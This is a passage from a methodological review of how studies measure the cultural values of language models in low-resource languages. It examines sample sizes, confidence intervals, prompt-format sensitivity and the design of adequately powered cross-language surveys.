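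Most speakers of low-resource languages live outside the countries for which Alemán and Woods consider the comparison valid. They report better results for the European Social Survey's short questionnaire on basic human values, but that survey covers only European countries and Israel.

The dispute matters most for studies that combine questions or compare countries, such as Agarwal and colleagues' placement of models on a cultural map built from ten World Values Survey questions. If those questions don't form the same dimensions in India as in the United States, a model's distance from India on the map is hard to interpret. Comparing a model's Hausa answers with Hausa speakers' answers to the same item is safer, because the item doesn't have to mean the same thing in Germany. The model and the respondents must still have understood the Hausa wording in the same way.

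## Small question sets, few languages and unstable answers

Even with a perfect translation, a result can depend on which questions, languages and people the study included. It can also depend on the wording of the question, the order of the answer options and chance.

### Four sample sizes

| Sample | Size in the study by Kazemi and colleagues | What a larger sample makes more certain |
|---|---|---|
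| Questions | 94 | That the result holds for values the study didn't ask about |
| Languages | 21 country-language pairs, 8 of them in low-resource languages | That it holds for other languages |
| Human respondents | At least 175 per pair | What the population thinks |
| Runs and wordings | 3 runs of 1 wording | How the model answers a given question |

A study can collect thousands of replies and still cover few questions. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) collected 12,960 replies for each combination of model, language and answer order by asking Hofstede's 24 questions ten times for each of 54 invented people. Two of the questions concern health, and the researchers set those answers to the neutral option, so the data cover only 22 questions. Agarwal and colleagues also asked few questions for their cultural map, collecting 100 replies to each of ten.

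### Margins of error in the published results

The margins and sample sizes below come from applying standard formulas to the published figures, except where a study is cited as the source.

If a model gets 35% of 94 questions wrong, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65/94), or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. This calculation assumes that the 94 questions are a random sample of all the value questions a survey might ask. Kazemi and colleagues found error rates under 15% in their lowest band and 30% to 45% in their highest, a gap too large for the choice of questions to explain. Within the highest band, however, two countries' error rates would have to differ by about 14 points for their order to be reliable.

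The number of languages limits what the study can show about web presence. To get an interval for a correlation r across n languages, researchers usually convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For GPT-4o, web presence explained 44% of the variance, so r is 0.66 and z is 0.80. With 21 pairs, the interval for z runs from 0.34 to 1.26, or from 11% to 72% of the variance. For GPT-4-turbo, the published figure is 72% and the interval runs from 43% to 88%. Neither interval includes zero, so some relationship probably exists in both models. But the intervals overlap, and the two percentages are not enough to establish that the relationship weakened between GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. Both models answered for the same 21 pairs, so comparing their errors pair by pair could give a clearer answer. Even with 60 languages, the interval around 44% would run from 24%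 to 62%.

Small numbers of respondents have a similar effect. Muthugala and colleagues kept each value that more than half of their 205 Sri Lankan respondents endorsed. If 53% endorse a value, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 60%, so the survey cannot show that most of the population supports it. About 57% would have to endorse the value to show that. They calculated their margins at 85% confidence, which narrows the interval to 48% to 58% but still includes 50%. These margins also assume a random sample, which an online survey of volunteers does not provide.

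### What pairing saves

Suppose a researcher wants to tell an accuracy of 60% in English from 50% in Hausa. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), the number of items needed in each language is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

This applies if the two languages have different items. If the items are the same, the researcher can subtract one language's score from the other's on each item. An item that is hard in both languages then adds little to the variation. When item scores in the two languages correlate at 0.5, about 193 items are enough.

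Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing two models' scores by question whenever both answer the same questions. In his worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between the scores reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.

Pairing does less to reduce the number of items needed when answers in the two languages are only weakly related. Kumar's stereotype scores correlated at only 0.23 between English items and their Hindi translations. At that correlation, the researcher would need about 300 items.

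### Why more runs do not replace questions

Asking a question again shows how much the model's answer to that question varies. It provides no information about questions that the study left out. Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

where K is the number of runs and n the number of questions. In one of his examples, answers are right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance between runs is 1/6. With these values, different uses of the same effort give very different margins:

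| Design | Replies | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 94 questions, 1 run | 94 | ±10.1 points |
| 94 questions, 3 runs | 282 | ±7.5 points |
| 94 questions, 10 runs | 940 | ±6.4 points |
| 94 questions, unlimited runs | unlimited | ±5.8 points |
| 282 questions, 1 run | 282 | ±5.8 points |

In Miller's example, asking 282 questions once each gives as precise a result as asking 94 questions an unlimited number of times. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't improve precision. It makes replies more repeatable, but a question that the model would answer correctly 60% of the time is then scored as correct every time. In the same example, this triples the variance between questions.

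However, more runs help in paired comparisons. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that variation between runs usually caused most of the noise left after pairing. On a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over runs. Wang compared different models on questions with right answers, so the gain may differ for one model answering value questions in two languages.

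Translations of the same question are not independent questions. In one of Miller's examples, a mathematics test has 250 problems in ten languages, or 2,500 questions. The correct standard error is 1.88 times the one calculated by treating all 2,500 as independent, so they are worth about 700 independent questions. Different wordings of the same question are not independent either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true margins of error are 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

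In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist each of the 840 replies was. On a five-point scale, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than national answers to five World Values Survey items.

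For Claude, a test that treats every reply as independent gives a statistic of 10.80, where about 2 is significant. Allowing for similarities between replies to the same dilemma or for the same country lowers it to between 3.86 and 6.81. The individualist lean is still significant, but the evidence is much weaker than it first appears, because replies to the same dilemma are so similar that Claude's 280 provide only about as much evidence as 34 independent ones. The paper describes the simpler test as conservative, but ignoring these similarities makes results look more significant than they are. Across the ten countries, the advice correlated with survey scores at only 0.37 to 0.42, which is not significant with so few countries.

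### Changing the format, the items and the instructions

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether measured cultural alignment stays stable under changes in method that should not affect it. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

Their first test used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with human answers from 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They reversed the order of the options and had models reply with either an option's number or its text. These format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of the national answers. The actual shifts may be larger, because the researchers multiplied each format's average by its share of the replies before subtracting, which halves the difference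 when the shares are equal.

The comparison shows that a difference of 0.1 between two countries' alignment scores could come from the format alone. It does not show that models are less stable than people, because survey respondents also react to the order of options, and Khan and colleagues had no human answers to the reversed versions.

In a second experiment, the models judged 600 pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers changed the method in four ways: asking for separate ratings instead of a comparison, changing the number of points on the scale, giving the model a different role, and asking for reasons before the rating. Across six cultural dimensions, 14 of the 24 tests were significant. Some of these changes are more substantial than reversing a list, since a person asked for reasons may also reach a different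 judgment.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the choice of items matters by grouping 65 countries by their scores on all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then on only some of them. Groups based on one or two dimensions agreed with the full grouping little better than chance. This held for both human and model scores, so alignment on individualism is a poor guide to alignment on other values. The model results are harder to interpret because each model answered for only 13 of the countries, which mixes differences between countries with differences between models.

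Country framings also worked badly. The average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people in different countries. With a prompt optimized by software on examples of human answers, the ratio was 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than any of the models.

The lower ratio may partly arise because a model has to choose a whole number, while the human figures appear to be national averages. If two countries average 2.4 and 2.6, they are 0.2 apart, but even the model's best answer for the first country, 2, is 0.4 away. A ratio near 2 could therefore arise even if the model chose the best available answer every time. The ratio of 6.14 is too large to explain this way.

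In Khan and colleagues' last example, GPT-4o seemed to value people from some countries more than others when it had to choose whose lives to save. When the scale included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues interpret this as valuing the people equally, but the model may instead have learned to avoid taking sides. Either way, a study that uses only one of the two scales would miss the effect of the neutral option.

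### Answer order and wording, by language

Rewriting or reordering a question has large effects in some studies and small ones in others. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the answer options for six models from 2023. Shuffling shifted Qwen-14B's answers by slightly more than the typical difference between nations in Hofstede's data. It shifted the other five models' answers by 23% to 68% of that difference.

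*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) changed the wording and answer options of World Values Survey questions in more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reports that the study found models favour the last option, regardless of its content. Other studies found a preference for the first option, so researchers cannot apply one standard correction and have to test both orders.

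*AuAu*'s own results are more reassuring. Reversing the options raised scores by an average of only 0.03 on a normalized scale, and models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. For open-ended replies, the correlation was 0.73.

Results also depend on how the researcher obtains the model's answers. Libovický, in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries. The model's measured similarity to people changed significantly depending on whether it reasoned before answering and whether the researcher sampled its replies or took the most probable one. These choices can make a model seem more or less similar to people than it is.

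Few studies measure stability separately for each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared models' answers to the original Political Compass statements with their answers to reworded versions. The correlations were 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French, so the models were no less stable in Spanish or French than in English. Answers can correlate this highly and still shift overall, and rewording the English statements did move most models to the right.

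*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) asked models yes-or-no knowledge questions about communities that live on both sides of a border. It repeated each question three times in English and Chinese. GPT in English gave the same answer every time for 98.0% of questions, while the least stable combination of model and language, a different model in Chinese, did so for 71.7%. Both the model and the language differ here, so the gap cannot be attributed to Chinese. Changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" left 99.1% of the stable answers unchanged.

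None of this evidence comes from a low-resource language. Kumar's stereotype scores were more stable under rewording in Hindi than in English, but the Hindi rewordings kept the contrasting words, so the comparison is unfair to English. Answers in Hausa or Amharic are plausibly less stable, because a model that understands a question poorly has less to base its answer on, but the studies so far do not establish this.

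### Whether larger models solve the problem

One reply to Khan and colleagues is that larger and newer models are more consistent. Huang and colleagues provide the strongest current evidence for this. They asked their eight models the same moral questions in several forms. A model's judgments across stories typically correlated at 0.90 or more between forms, excluding "yes" or "no" answers to negative questions, which were unreliable. The remaining biases were small on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, models favored the second option by 0.05 and the option that repeated a word from the question by 0.08.

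Much of that consistency comes from stories on which every model agrees, such as those about clear moral violations. When Huang and colleagues removed what the models had in common, the rest of GPT-6.1 sol's judgments still correlated at 0.69 to 0.97 between languages. The range was 0.14 to 0.50 for Qwen3.8-27B and about zero to 0.54 for GPT-6 luna. Some current models are therefore much more consistent than others in their distinctive judgments, even across six languages that all have plenty of text.

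Among older models, the larger ones did not always give more stable answers. When Zhong and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama 2's answers changed more in the 70-billion-parameter version than in the two smaller ones.

Greater consistency would reduce the number of runs and wordings a study needs, but not the number of questions, languages or respondents. Consistency is also not evidence of alignment, since a model that gives the American answer every time is consistent.

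### Why low-resource languages have small sets

The first constraint is the number of human survey answers available in each language. The latest World Values Survey covers 66 countries and territories, and where interviewers used several languages, each language accounts for only part of the national sample. A sample of 175 respondents, the minimum Kazemi and colleagues use, has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points for a result near 50%. A higher minimum would make the estimates more precise but exclude some languages.

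Adding countries can also reduce the number of questions. Kazemi and colleagues dropped 17 questions that had no results for at least one country. The missing results were for Iran, Zimbabwe, Tajikistan and Nigeria, three of which supply low-resource languages. They dropped five more questions because references to the direction of writing might have confused the model.

Checking the wording takes people who know both languages well. Three reviewers checking three wordings of 200 questions would have to make 1,800 judgments per language. Even studies of well-resourced languages run short of such people. Huang and colleagues had native readers for their English, Chinese, German and Japanese questions, but not for Korean and French, and they used 45 stories in those two languages instead of up to 105.

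### A design that would be large enough

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's Hausa answers are closer to Hausa speakers' views or to its own English answers. They would need to ask roughly 200 to 300 questions, each in both languages, to detect a 10-point difference. The World Values Survey has only 259 core questions, and many do not suit a model, so the researchers would have to add questions from other surveys or collect new human answers.

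Each question should have several wordings that native speakers have checked, and the options should appear in both orders. With 300 questions, three wordings, two orders and three runs, each condition requires 5,400 replies. Testing both languages, each with and without a country framing, makes four conditions and 21,600 replies per model. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool for giving questionnaires to models, can reverse or randomize the options and change their labels automatically. Comparisons with respondents should mainly use the official wording, because the other wordings test stability and have no human answers to compare against.

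As a baseline, researchers should score random answers with the same program and report the result next to the model's. A second baseline should use the average answer across all countries for each question. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of most scales, which favours countries with average opinions. A third could predict answers from the similarity between questions' texts. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), current models did not always beat such a method on English surveys.

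To calculate the intervals, the researchers can repeatedly draw questions at random from their set and recalculate the result each time. All wordings, orders and runs of a question must stay together in each draw. The researchers should redraw the human respondents as well, and if the claim is about low-resource languages in general, they also have to redraw whole languages. A study needs about 29 languages to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between web presence and alignment. With eight low-resource languages, even the interval is unreliable, so it is safer to report each language separately.

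Testing many results separately makes a false finding more likely. In 21 independent tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for this across all comparisons and calculates how many items a study needs, including when the items are paired. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance, which would stop them from choosing the format or scoring rule after seeing the results.
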